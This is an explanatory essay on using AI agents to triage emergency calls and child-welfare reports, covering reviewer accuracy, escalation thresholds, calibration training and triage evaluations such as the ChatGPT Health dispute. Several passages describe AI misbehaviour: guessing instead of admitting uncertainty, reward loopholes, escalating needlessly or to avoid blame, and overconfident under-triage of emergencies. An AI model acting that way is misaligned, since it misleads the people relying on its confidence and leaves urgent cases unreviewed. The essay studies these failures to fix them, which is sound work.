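In emergency dispatch, a tool can be better than people at a task and still fail to help them. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software that listens to emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a possible cardiac arrest. Across all the calls it processed, the software recognised 85.0% of arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%.

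When the software suspected an arrest, the trial randomly displayed or suppressed the alert. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of confirmed arrests with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were no faster with the alert either. The software had already detected every arrest in the comparison, so the dispatchers who saw alerts missed 22 arrests despite a warning on the screen.

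The trial leaves open whether the alerts helped. Blomberg and colleagues had planned it to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so a gain that large was impossible. The result is compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of nearly seven points.

False alerts are a likely reason for the weak response. More than four out of five alerts concerned a patient who was not in cardiac arrest, so dispatchers who ignored an alert were usually right. The researchers calculated that following every alert would have caught 54 more arrests but sent a full emergency response to 1,519 more calls, or about 28 for each additional arrest caught. This could well be worthwhile, since a person in cardiac arrest needs chest compressions within minutes. But the service should make that choice in advance, as it should for any trade-off between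 kinds of mistake, whereas the trial left it to each dispatcher during the call.

According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the alert also gave no explanation of how the software reached its predictions. A dispatcher might respond better to an alert that quoted the caller's description of the patient's breathing, though the Copenhagen trial didn't test this.

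The evidence has grown slowly since. A later systematic review, *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, includes only three studies on recognising cardiac arrest or starting the emergency response. Dispatchers in Seattle now receive AI prompts that they are free to ignore, the same arrangement that showed no clear benefit in Copenhagen.

### When review makes decisions worse

A reviewer can correct a wrong judgment or spoil a right one. Suppose the agent is wrong on a share e of the cases, and the reviewer corrects a share c of its mistakes but wrongly overturns a share s of its correct judgments. Review changes accuracy by

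ec − (1 − e)s

The table shows the effect on 100 reviewed reports when c is 60% and s is 5%.

| Agent's error rate | Mistakes corrected | Correct judgments spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 4.75 | −1.75 |
| 10% | 6 | 4.5 | +1.5 |
| 30% | 18 | 3.5 | +14.5 |

The same reviewer improves the results when the agent is wrong on 10% of reports and worsens them when the agent is wrong on 5%. The break-even error rate is s/(c + s), or about 7.7% here. This is one reason to send reviewers mainly doubtful cases, apart from saving their time.

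In an experiment described in *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022), participants were more willing to use automated recommendations if they could adjust them, but their adjustments made the final decisions less accurate. An agency that adds a review step to increase acceptance may also make its decisions less accurate.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether review is worthwhile, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose the agent proposes to downgrade 100 reports, five of which are urgent. The reviewer saves three of the five and wrongly refuses 4.75 of the other downgrades. If each review counts as a loss of 1, a wrong downgrade as 50 and a wrong refusal as 4, the reviewer prevents a loss of 150 and adds one of 19. The net benefit of 131 is greater than the loss of 100 from doing the reviews, even though accuracy fell. A manager who judged reviewers only by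 their accuracy would wrongly stop these reviews.

### Independent information, time and freedom to disagree

Reviewers can correct an agent most easily when they have information it lacks. If the agent misses 10% of urgent reports and a reviewer independently misses 20%, together they miss only 2%. But if they make the same mistakes because both lack the same fact, together they can still miss 10%, as many as the agent alone.

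In Allegheny County the workers had the call itself and the correct records, and in the Colorado trial the algorithm had no access to the current report. The Copenhagen dispatchers had much less of an advantage because the software processed the same conversation they heard. These differences in information could explain much of the contrast between the results, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

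A scoring tool doesn't use the caller's story, so the reviewer has information that the tool lacks. An agent that runs on a language model reads the same story and records as its reviewer, who may then have nothing new to add. The results from Allegheny and Colorado may therefore overstate how well people would correct a newer agent. An operator can restore some independence by letting reviewers phone the person who made the report, search record systems that the agent can't reach, or ask a colleague who knows the family.

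Using that information takes time. The Douglas County teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, twice as long as the hotline's reviewer has. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the score helped most with reports that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes. Those reports were also more complicated, so the extra time may not have caused the benefit. Still, De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research that found time pressure can make people rely too much on automated advice. Tired reviewers also miss more. If the reviewer has time only to read the agent's summary and approve it, the hotline should not count that approval as a check.

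Reviewers must also be able to act on what they find. UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?* describes two US states that used risk scores in child welfare. In one, workers had to decide cases by the score alone, although the score's developers had never intended this, and some workers deliberately changed scores to get the outcome they thought right. Such changes can corrupt the records that developers later use to train an agent. In the other state, most workers didn't really use the score, so the freedom to depart from a score isn't enough to produce good review.

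A rule that makes one decision harder than another also limits this freedom. Allegheny's requirement for a supervisor's approval made declining an investigation harder than starting one, and the hint of automation bias appeared in exactly those cases. Such a rule can be right where a missed child would suffer far more than a family visited needlessly, but the operator should adopt it for that reason, not on the assumption that the agent is correct. For other decisions, disagreeing with the agent should take no more steps than agreeing. The form can ask for a short reason either way, so that a hurried reviewer doesn't save time by agreeing.

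## Training an agent to escalate at the right times

A reviewer can only correct the cases that reach them. The cases an agent escalates depend partly on the operator's threshold and partly on habits its language model learned from training that was mostly unrelated to triage. Most operators can't train a model from scratch, but they can write its instructions, train an existing model further on examples, or correct its confidence afterwards with a formula.

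### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that in the version of 29 October 2026, honesty includes being truthful about uncertainty. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which compares this version with the previous one, says the model should ask the user about an unclear request or offer a safer alternative. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its guess about what the user would decide as the user's decision.

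OpenAI doesn't want its models to stop whenever a detail is missing, though. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says a model working as an agent should fill in details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the world. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say this involves keeping irreversible actions to a minimum, disclosing them, and choosing reversible ones where possible. On the hotline, this would favour moving a doubtful report down the queue over closing it.

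The October version lets a user explicitly override the principle about side effects. Mowshowitz regrets this, although it may make no practical difference. It could matter on a hotline, where the "user" may be whoever is on the phone. OpenAI ranks the operator's instructions above the user's, so the limits on closing and diverting cases belong in the operator's instructions. Enforcing those limits in ordinary software that the model cannot change is safer still.

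Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a similar document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026). Its list of honesty properties, quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, includes "calibrated". On long tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to avoid needless waiting, for example by asking a question and continuing with other work. But it wants Claude to be especially careful before potentially destructive actions, when pausing for a person is most likely to be worth the delay.

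These instructions are sensible, but the operator still has to decide how many reviews a missed report is worth, which actions count as irreversible on its service, and who will answer when the agent pauses. A developer can't settle these questions for every service that uses its model. Mowshowitz also criticises many of the new examples in the Model Spec for having obvious answers, which don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. An operator's own examples can have the same flaw. If the threshold for a downgrade is 98%, the agent will learn more from examples at 97% and 99% than from examples at 60%.

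OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models in actual use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". An operator therefore has to measure when a model escalates.

### When eight models escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this in April 2026 in eight models from four families. They used records of real outcomes and human decisions: whether hotel guests cancelled, whether a lender approved a loan, whether people found a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. They also tested the models on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, but reported those results separately because they are not a typical task for an agent.

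Each test had two turns. In the first, the model received a case and made a prediction. The case usually came with an accuracy figure from a simple statistical model, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. In the second, the model saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers repeated this at many levels of accuracy and estimated the level at which each model would escalate half the time, which they call the implicit threshold. The last column of the table shows how bad a mistake would have to be to justify that threshold, according to the usual threshold formula.

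| Model | Implicit threshold | How bad a mistake would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | No number is high enough |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No number is high enough |

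A threshold over 100% means that, on the straight line the researchers fitted to the results, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were always right. The line is a rough summary, because some models escalated more at one level of accuracy than at a slightly lower one. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, since the models had not been told how bad a mistake would be compared with a review. But an operator can't infer a model's threshold from its developer or its size. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, which come from the same developer, differ by 38 points, and size doesn't predict which model is more cautious. With the hotline's threshold of 98% for a downgrade, six of the eight models would often act alone when they should escalate, and the other two would escalate most reports that they could safely decide.

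The researchers also estimated each model's implied estimate of its own accuracy. They removed the accuracy figure, counted how often the model escalated, and found the figure that had produced the same escalation rate when it was given. On this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case, or 66%. Their implied accuracy averaged between 76% and 97%, while their real accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. This method assumes that a model keeps the same threshold for escalating when the figure is removed, which may not be true.

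How accurate a model thought it was had little to do with how readily it escalated. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimate of its own accuracy, 97%, yet it was among the models that escalated most. GPT-5-mini slightly underestimated its accuracy on most types of case but acted alone more readily than any other model. An operator who checks only whether a model's confidence is accurate will therefore not learn when it escalates. These models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, so the numbers are probably out of date, but the test is easy to repeat.

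### Stating the costs and training on worked examples

Telling a model how bad a wrong answer is compared with escalating might help it escalate at the right times. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, so a model should act only when it is more than 75% confident in its answer. They counted how often each model made the right choice between acting and escalating, with and without extra reasoning before the answer.

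| What the model had | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither costs nor extra reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Extra reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen improved much only when it was told the costs and allowed to reason. Reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate, but it also made the model escalate less, so its choices were no better overall. GPT-5-mini improved with either one, perhaps because OpenAI doesn't let users switch its reasoning off completely. The results with extra reasoning are less precise because they come from 50 cases per condition instead of 250. An operator should still state the costs and allow the model to reason, since both are easy. But even with the accuracy figure and the costs, GPT-5-mini still made the wrong choice about 13% of the time.

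Further training worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on written-out calculations that used the accuracy given in the case to find the error rate, then multiplied it by the harm of a mistake, measured in reviews. For example, if accuracy is 91% and a mistake is as bad as ten reviews, the expected harm is 10 × 0.09 = 0.9 reviews. This is less than one review, so the model should act.

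After this training, the model made the right choice in 98.3% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and the wording of the costs. It scored 100% on the film ratings, which the researchers had left out of training, so it had learned a method it could apply to a new subject.

The model needed someone to supply the accuracy figure. When the researchers removed the figure, the score fell to about 84%, because the model invented one, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. Even 84% overstates how well the model judged individual cases, because any figure in that range gives the same choice in every case once it's known how bad a mistake is compared with a review. If a mistake is as bad as two reviews, the model should always act, and if it is as bad as 20 or 50, it should always escalate. These choices were often right because the harms were so unequal. When a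 mistake was as bad as four reviews, so that the true accuracy mattered, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

The training had therefore taught the model a calculation that one line of code can do. A hotline should leave the comparison with the threshold to code and concentrate on getting a trustworthy figure to compare. One source is the agent's own record, such as its accuracy on the last 500 school reports that a panel checked. But that figure is an average, so it is the same for easy and hard school reports. The agent also needs a confidence estimate that varies from case to case.

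### Why right-or-wrong rewards favour guessing

Developers train many of the latest models with reinforcement learning. The model tries a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a correct judgment earns 1 point, while a wrong one and an escalation both earn 0. An agent that is only 30% sure earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by escalating, so it will learn to guess however unsure it is.

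Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models have this flaw. They suggest announcing a confidence target t, such as 98%, and scoring 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, which is −49 at 98%. Subtracting the hotline's penalties (0 for a right downgrade, 1 for a review and 50 for a wrong downgrade) from 1 gives the same scores. An agent trained on them should learn to act alone only when it is at least 98% sure. But if staff later decide that a wrong downgrade is as bad as 100 reviews, the agent may need retraining. Training it to have accurate confidence is usually better, because accurate confidence works with any threshold.

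The reward must then depend on the confidence the agent states. Suppose the agent is right on 70% of a certain kind of report. The table shows its average score for each confidence it could state, under three scoring methods. The right-or-wrong reward depends only on whether the judgment was right. The linear reward is the stated confidence, c, after a right judgment and 1 − c after a wrong one. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is a penalty of (c − y)², where y is 1 if the judgment was right and 0 if it was wrong.

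| Stated confidence | Right-or-wrong reward | Linear reward | Brier penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, the agent has no reason to state any particular confidence. The linear reward looks fair but pays most for claiming certainty. Only the Brier penalty is best at the true figure of 70%. If the agent is right with probability p, its average penalty is

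p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the agent's stated confidence, and the second is zero only when c equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

If developers use the Brier penalty alone, an agent can avoid any penalty by giving a judgment it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) fixed this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* by adding a point for a right answer. The reward becomes y − (c − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the agent's stated confidence. An honest agent whose judgment has probability p of being right then gets an average reward of p², so it does best by choosing the judgment most likely to be right and stating its true confidence. They prove that this works for any proper scoring rule with a bounded penalty.

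They tested the reward on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, using questions that required it to combine several facts. After ordinary right-or-wrong training, the model's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points. With the Brier reward, the gap was 3 points and accuracy was about the same. Calibration also improved on other kinds of questions, but the gap there was larger. Stangel, Bani-Harouni and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used a logarithmic penalty instead and also found better calibration, including on tasks the model wasn't trained on.

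The choice between these penalties could matter for triage. The Brier score adds the same penalty, 0.0025, for claiming 98% when the truth is 93% as for claiming 55% when the truth is 50%. On the hotline, only the error near 98% changes a decision. It leads the agent to downgrade a report without escalating, for an expected loss of 3.5 reviews, when escalating would use only 1. A logarithmic penalty is nearly eight times as large for that error as for the one near 50%. But it has no upper limit, so the proof by Damani and colleagues doesn't cover it.

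Both experiments used questions with known answers. A hotline's operator rarely knows the right answer for a report, especially one that nobody investigated. The results therefore show that the reward can work, but not that an operator could supply the data for it. To get that data, the operator would have to pay a panel to judge a large set of past reports.

Despite better training methods, some leading models still often guess when they don't know a fact. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often this happens. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The Astra and Opus figures are for maximum effort and Carbon's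 is for high effort, so the comparison isn't exact, but the differences are large.

A low guessing rate doesn't by itself make a model a good triage agent. A model that can't answer 10 questions in 100 and guesses on half of them gives five wrong answers and leaves five questions for someone else. A model that can't answer 50 and guesses on a tenth of them also gives five wrong answers, but leaves 45 questions. The test also covers factual questions, and judging urgency is a different skill. The figures are a good reason to try several models on a service's own cases before choosing one.

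### Correcting confidence after training

If a model's confidence is too high or too low in a regular way, an operator can correct it without retraining the model. A common method is Platt scaling, which the computer scientist John Platt introduced in 1999. It converts a stated probability c into

corrected probability = σ(A × ln(c/(1 − c)) + B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

A program chooses A and B to fit a set of past cases with known answers. A stretches or shrinks the confidence, while B shifts every case towards one answer. If A is 0.5 and B is 0, for example, the formula takes the square root of the odds. A stated 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1, becomes 3 to 1, or 75%. A stated 99% becomes about 91%. The agent would then have to state 99.96% to reach the hotline's 98% threshold for a downgrade.

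*ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, August 2026) applied this to 955 lung nodules, small growths that are sometimes cancerous. Radiologists had already rated features such as each nodule's shape and edge. A program turned the ratings into a sentence, which a language model used to estimate the probability of cancer. When the probability was below 22% or above 78%, the language model's answer was final. The other nodules went to a specialist image model. The table shows the effect of Platt scaling.

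| | Stated confidence | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between confidence and accuracy | 8.5 points | 4.2 points |
| Coverage | 65.5% | 76.5% |
| Brier score | 0.1239 | 0.1230 |

The correction halved the calibration gap and let the language model decide 11% more of all cases. But the Brier score barely changed, because Platt scaling can't make a model better at distinguishing dangerous nodules from harmless ones. It also keeps the cases in the same order as long as A is positive.

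Since coverage rose, the correction must have moved many cases away from 50%, possibly because the language model had overstated the chance of cancer. This is surprising because Islam and colleagues describe the original confidence as too high, and shrinking it towards 50% would have sent more cases to the image model. Because the correction doesn't change the order of the cases, an operator could have got the same decisions from the original numbers by choosing different cutoffs on past cases. Platt scaling is still worth doing if the operator wants to use the threshold formula, which requires correct probabilities.

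The study is weaker evidence for escalation to people because its doubtful cases went to another model, and the gain in accuracy was modest. The two models together were right on 86.9% of nodules, compared with 83.0% for the language model alone and 85.1% for the image model alone. The researchers also left out every nodule that radiologists had rated as ambiguous, as is common with these data. This removes many of the cases that a triage agent most needs to escalate, so coverage on a real caseload would probably be lower.

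Islam and colleagues also calculate an upper limit on the combined error rate, which holds with 95% probability. Each of their test sets had only 191 nodules, so the limit is 8.9 points above the measured error rate. In the worst set, the measured rate was 16.8% and the limit was 25.6%. By the same formula, a hotline would need about 15,000 cases with known answers to reduce the margin to one point.

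### How training goes wrong

An agent can learn to escalate everything. Suppose that early in training it is right on 90% of downgrades, and the reward penalizes a wrong one as much as 50 reviews. Acting alone then has an average penalty equal to 5 reviews, while escalating has a penalty of 1, so training pushes the agent to escalate every case. It then gets no more feedback on its own judgments and never learns that on some kinds of report it is right 99.5% of the time. Developers can avoid this by having the agent record a judgment and its confidence in it before deciding whether to escalate, as in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's test, and by scoring that judgment even when the agent escalates.

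A similar problem arises when an agent escalates to avoid blame, which is harder to spot because the agent still decides plenty of cases alone. It happens when training counts the agent's own mistakes but not the mistakes reviewers make on the cases it hands over. Suppose the agent is 96% sure that a report can wait, and 5% of such reports would still be wrongly downgraded after review. Acting alone loses 0.04 × 50 = 2 reviews. Escalating loses 1 review plus 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, or 3.5 in total. If training leaves out the reviewer's mistakes, it counts a loss of only 1 for escalating, so the agent will hand over the report even though the family would be better off if it didn't.

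The remedy is to score the agent on the final result of every case, whoever decided it, and to deduct points for the reviewer's time. Operators can also cause the problem by accident when they update the agent. If they add a training example each time the agent wrongly decides a case alone, but never when it escalates one needlessly, they teach it that escalating is always safe.

An agent may also learn reviewers' habits as if they were the truth. In three of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's four main datasets, the "right" answer was what a person had decided or preferred. In *ConfTriage*, it was radiologists' opinion of each nodule, not a laboratory test. Islam and colleagues compared individual readings with the consensus of the other radiologists and found that agreement ranged from 71% to 89% across the four reader positions. A model trained on such labels learns to predict what people will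 decide, which is the wrong target.

Suppose the hotline's reviewers order a same-day visit for 70% of the reports from one neighbourhood, but a careful panel would order one for only 50%. Training on the reviewers' decisions teaches the agent to give those reports a 70% chance of being urgent, and no reward based on the same decisions will correct the error. The bias can grow if reviewers see the agent's guesses and approve them to save time, and developers then train on those approvals, because the training reinforces the agent's guesses even when they are wrong.

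Developers should therefore train on judgments that people made without seeing the agent's guess, and compare some of those judgments with later outcomes such as hospital admissions. They should also keep disagreements in the data. If three of five panel members would send someone today, the training target can be 60% instead of "same day". An agent trained with the Brier score does best by stating 60%, and a reviewer can then see that experienced people would disagree about the case. If developers left out such reports, as the lung study left out ambiguous nodules, the agent would have no examples of real doubt to learn from.

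Finally, an agent's confidence estimates may be accurate only for the kinds of case it was trained on. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's test, GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, and its real accuracy was 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on some loan applications and overestimated it by up to 27 points on some Wikipedia comments. An operator who looked only at the average would have thought the model was well calibrated.

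Platt scaling can hide this problem too, because using the same A and B for all cases may correct the average while leaving large errors in opposite directions for different types of case. If the hotline's agent is ten points too confident on reports from neighbours and ten points too cautious on reports from schools, it needs a separate correction for each, provided there are enough checked cases to fit both. Rare types of report won't have enough checked cases, so they should go to a person regardless of the agent's confidence. If a service buys an agent that was trained on emergency calls, the agent may use a threshold correctly, but its 98% confidence is little guide to child-welfare reports until someone has compared its confidence with results on those reports.

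## Testing the agent before and after it goes live

An agent needs other tests besides a comparison of its confidence with results. A sensible sequence starts with cheap tests that can't harm anyone and ends with tests that measure what happens to people.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Accuracy on thousands of ordinary cases | What happened in cases nobody investigated |
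| Written test cases | Behaviour on rare, dangerous or new kinds of case | How often the agent will be wrong in practice |
| Shadow run (the agent ranks live cases but nobody acts on its output) | Performance on current cases and data feeds | How staff and callers respond to the agent |
| Limited trial with random assignment | Whether people are better off with the agent | Rare harms, unless the trial is very large |
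| Monitoring | Whether performance has changed since launch | Whether the agent caused the change |

### What to measure

Suppose a panel has judged 1,000 of the hotline's past reports and found 200 of them urgent. The agent escalates 300 and decides the other 700 alone. It downgrades 500 of those, including five urgent ones. These five mistakes are 0.5% of all reports, 1% of the agent's downgrades and 2.5% of urgent reports. The 1% matters most, because nobody checked those decisions and because the 98% threshold limits the same quantity. The operator should report the 2.5% too, since an agent can lower the 1% just by downgrading more obviously minor reports.

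An error rate means little without the coverage. The table shows the same 1,000 reports at three thresholds. The loss counts each escalation as 1 review and each missed urgent report as 50 reviews, and it ignores other mistakes.

| Coverage | Escalations | Urgent reports the agent wrongly downgrades alone | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 450 | 3 | 600 reviews |
| 70% | 300 | 5 | 550 reviews |
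| 80% | 200 | 9 | 650 reviews |

An escalation is missed when the agent decides a case alone and gets it wrong, and needless when the agent hands over a case it had judged correctly. Raising coverage from 70% to 80% avoids 100 escalations, 96 of them needless, but the agent also misses four more urgent reports. Even the best threshold here produces many needless escalations, so an operator shouldn't try to eliminate them.

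The operator should check calibration separately for each group of people and type of report, and should also check that the agent's confidence varies at all. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 95.6% of the chatbots' confidence ratings were "high" in a test with 112 written psychiatric cases. The chatbots rated their confidence "high" on all 23 emergencies that they under-triaged, so a threshold based on these ratings would have escalated none of the 23.

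The agent may also recognise a smaller share of urgent cases in some groups than in others. In *AI Triage in Primary Care*, Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2026) give an invented example in which the rate is 90% for the least deprived white patients and 69% for the most deprived minority-ethnic patients. They would investigate any gap above five points and any group below 80%. The 69% comes from only 80 urgent cases, so the true rate could be from about 58% to 78%. That range is still below 80%, but a five-point gap between groups this small could easily be due to chance. Measuring the rate to within five points would take about 330 urgent cases, or 11 months of reports if a group sends the hotline one urgent report a day.

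The last measure is the time from when an urgent case arrives until someone who can make the person safe reaches them. It should include cases that the agent escalated, diverted or closed, which Seattle's figures for its nurse line leave out. An average can mislead because it omits people who were never reached. If staff reach nine urgent families within two hours but never reach the tenth because the agent closed the report, the average is still two hours or less. The share of families reached within four hours is 90%, because it counts the tenth family as not reached.

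### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the panel checks 300 reports that the agent downgraded alone and finds no urgent ones. The agent may still miss some. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of finding no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 1% and 300 cases, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The result is therefore good evidence against a miss rate above 1%, but it can't rule out a rate slightly below that. Setting the chance at 5% and solving for n gives

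n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last column of the table assumes that the agent downgrades 50 reports a day.

| Miss rate to rule out | Cases needed if the panel finds no misses | Cases needed if it finds one | What this rate would mean on the hotline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | One missed urgent report every 2 days |
| 0.5% | 600 | 950 | One every 4 days |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | One every 20 days |

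Checking 300 reports takes 30 hours at six minutes each, and is enough to show that the agent's average downgrade is well within the 2% limit. A service that wants to promise no more than one missed child in 1,000 downgrades needs to check 3,000 reports, which takes 300 hours.

### Past cases and missing outcomes

Past cases are the easiest way to reach such numbers, but the hotline knows most about the families it investigated. For the others, a record without harm may mean that the child was safe or that nobody looked. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determined which cases now have a known outcome.

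*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, November 2026) used 10,030 emergency-department records to compare two tools that advise patients on how urgently they need care. One tool was GPT-5.2 with instructions, and the other used a statistical model to set the urgency level. The hospital had admitted all of these patients, and only 43 were at either of the two least urgent levels. The results can therefore show how well the tools separate very urgent patients from fairly urgent ones, but not whether either tool can pick out people who could safely go elsewhere, which is the main question for an agent that diverts cases.

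The comparison is still useful for finding weaknesses. GPT-5.2 gave too low a level to 13.1% of patients, and the statistical model did so for 29.8%. But GPT-5.2 under-triaged 67.1% of patients in the most urgent category, nearly always by one level, and 26.3% of patients with acute neurological complaints. Some of these differences from the nurses' recorded levels may not be errors, because the nurses could see the patients and their vital signs. In a separate test on 40 cases, the statistical model gave the same level on every repeat, while GPT-5.2 gave its most common answer 85% of the time. An operator who checked only consistency would have chosen the statistical model, even though it under-triaged more patients.

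Reviewing a random sample of the cases that the agent downgrades or diverts corrects for selective labels. Suppose the hotline's agent downgrades 1,500 reports in 30 days, and each day a program picks ten of them at random for a reviewer to check, which takes about an hour. If six of the 300 prove urgent, the best estimate is that 2% of the downgrades, or 30 reports, were wrong. The true number could be from about 11 to 65, but the estimate no longer depends on which families the staff happened to visit.

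The hotline could check one in five of the downgrades closest to the threshold and one in 50 of the rest. Each miss found in the first group would stand for five, and each miss in the second for 50, so two misses near the threshold and one elsewhere would give an estimate of 60. This finds more mistakes for the same work than checking all downgrades at the same rate, but a single miss in the lightly checked group raises the estimate by 50.

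An audit is limited by what the reviewer knows, so the reviewer should phone the person who made the report as well as read the file. The reviewer should also judge the case before seeing the agent's judgment. A home visit would reveal more, but visiting a family purely to test software is hard to justify. Later hospital records can show some of what the phone calls missed. For diverted cases, the reviewer should contact the person directly, since the service that received the case may not know what happened either.

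### The ChatGPT Health dispute

Written test cases can cover dangers too rare to appear in the records, and the people who write them decide the right answers in advance. The results can depend heavily on the test's format, as a dispute over ChatGPT Health shows. OpenAI launched this consumer health tool in January 2026. The next month, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that the tool had under-triaged 52% of emergencies.

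The researchers wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions, which produced 960 responses. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, whether there was a barrier to care, and whether the message contained a potentially misleading remark, such as someone playing down the symptoms. The prompt required the tool to choose one of four lettered options, from "fine to monitor at home" to "go to the ER now", even if it would normally ask questions first. Three physicians had decided the right level for each case, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

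The 52% is 33 errors in 64 responses, all to versions of only four cases. Two of the cases described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The researchers later added cases of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, and the tool got all 128 responses right.

In the study's published peer-review file, a referee objected that the tool had not really faced 960 tests, because the variations mostly didn't affect its answers. The same objection applies to the good result, because its 128 responses come from only eight cases. Eight independent successes are compatible with a miss rate as high as 31%, whereas 128 would rule out a rate above about 2%.

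Changing one detail at a time did reveal some weaknesses. In borderline cases, the tool's advice shifted in 13.3% of responses when the prompt included a misleading remark and in 3.3% when it didn't. In one case about suicidal thoughts, the tool displayed a crisis message in all 16 versions without lab results and vital signs, and in none of the 16 with them. A hotline could test its agent the same way, for example by adding an irrelevant school grade to an urgent report.

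An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test didn't reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT usually go, and DHInsights reports that the company argued the tool is meant to ask follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that real patients would describe their symptoms less clearly, so performance was unlikely to be better, though neither side had data from actual use.

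In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) then gave the same 60 cases to six leading models in different formats. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself because OpenAI doesn't offer it in their region. In some formats, they rewrote the cases in words a patient might use, keeping all the facts. When the models answered in ordinary prose, two of them, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, each converted all the answers into letters.

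| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Right on all 60 cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's words | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Prose answers therefore produced an under-triage rate close to the original 52%, while letter answers produced much lower rates. But an earlier experiment by the same researchers had the opposite result. On one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to give a letter and in all 25 when it answered in prose. GPT-5.2 recommended it in four runs with a letter and 25 in prose. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had at first concluded that natural conversation improved the models' triage, but they withdraw this as a general claim in the latest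 version of their paper.

Part of the explanation is that the scale had no letter for "today". All the prose answers that counted as under-triage received the letter for "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", but many of them told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood-sugar reading was high. Across all the cases, 60% of the prose answers made the advice depend on something the patient still had to check or report. The models wrote a new response for each format, so the study can't separate a change in their advice from a change in how that advice was scored.

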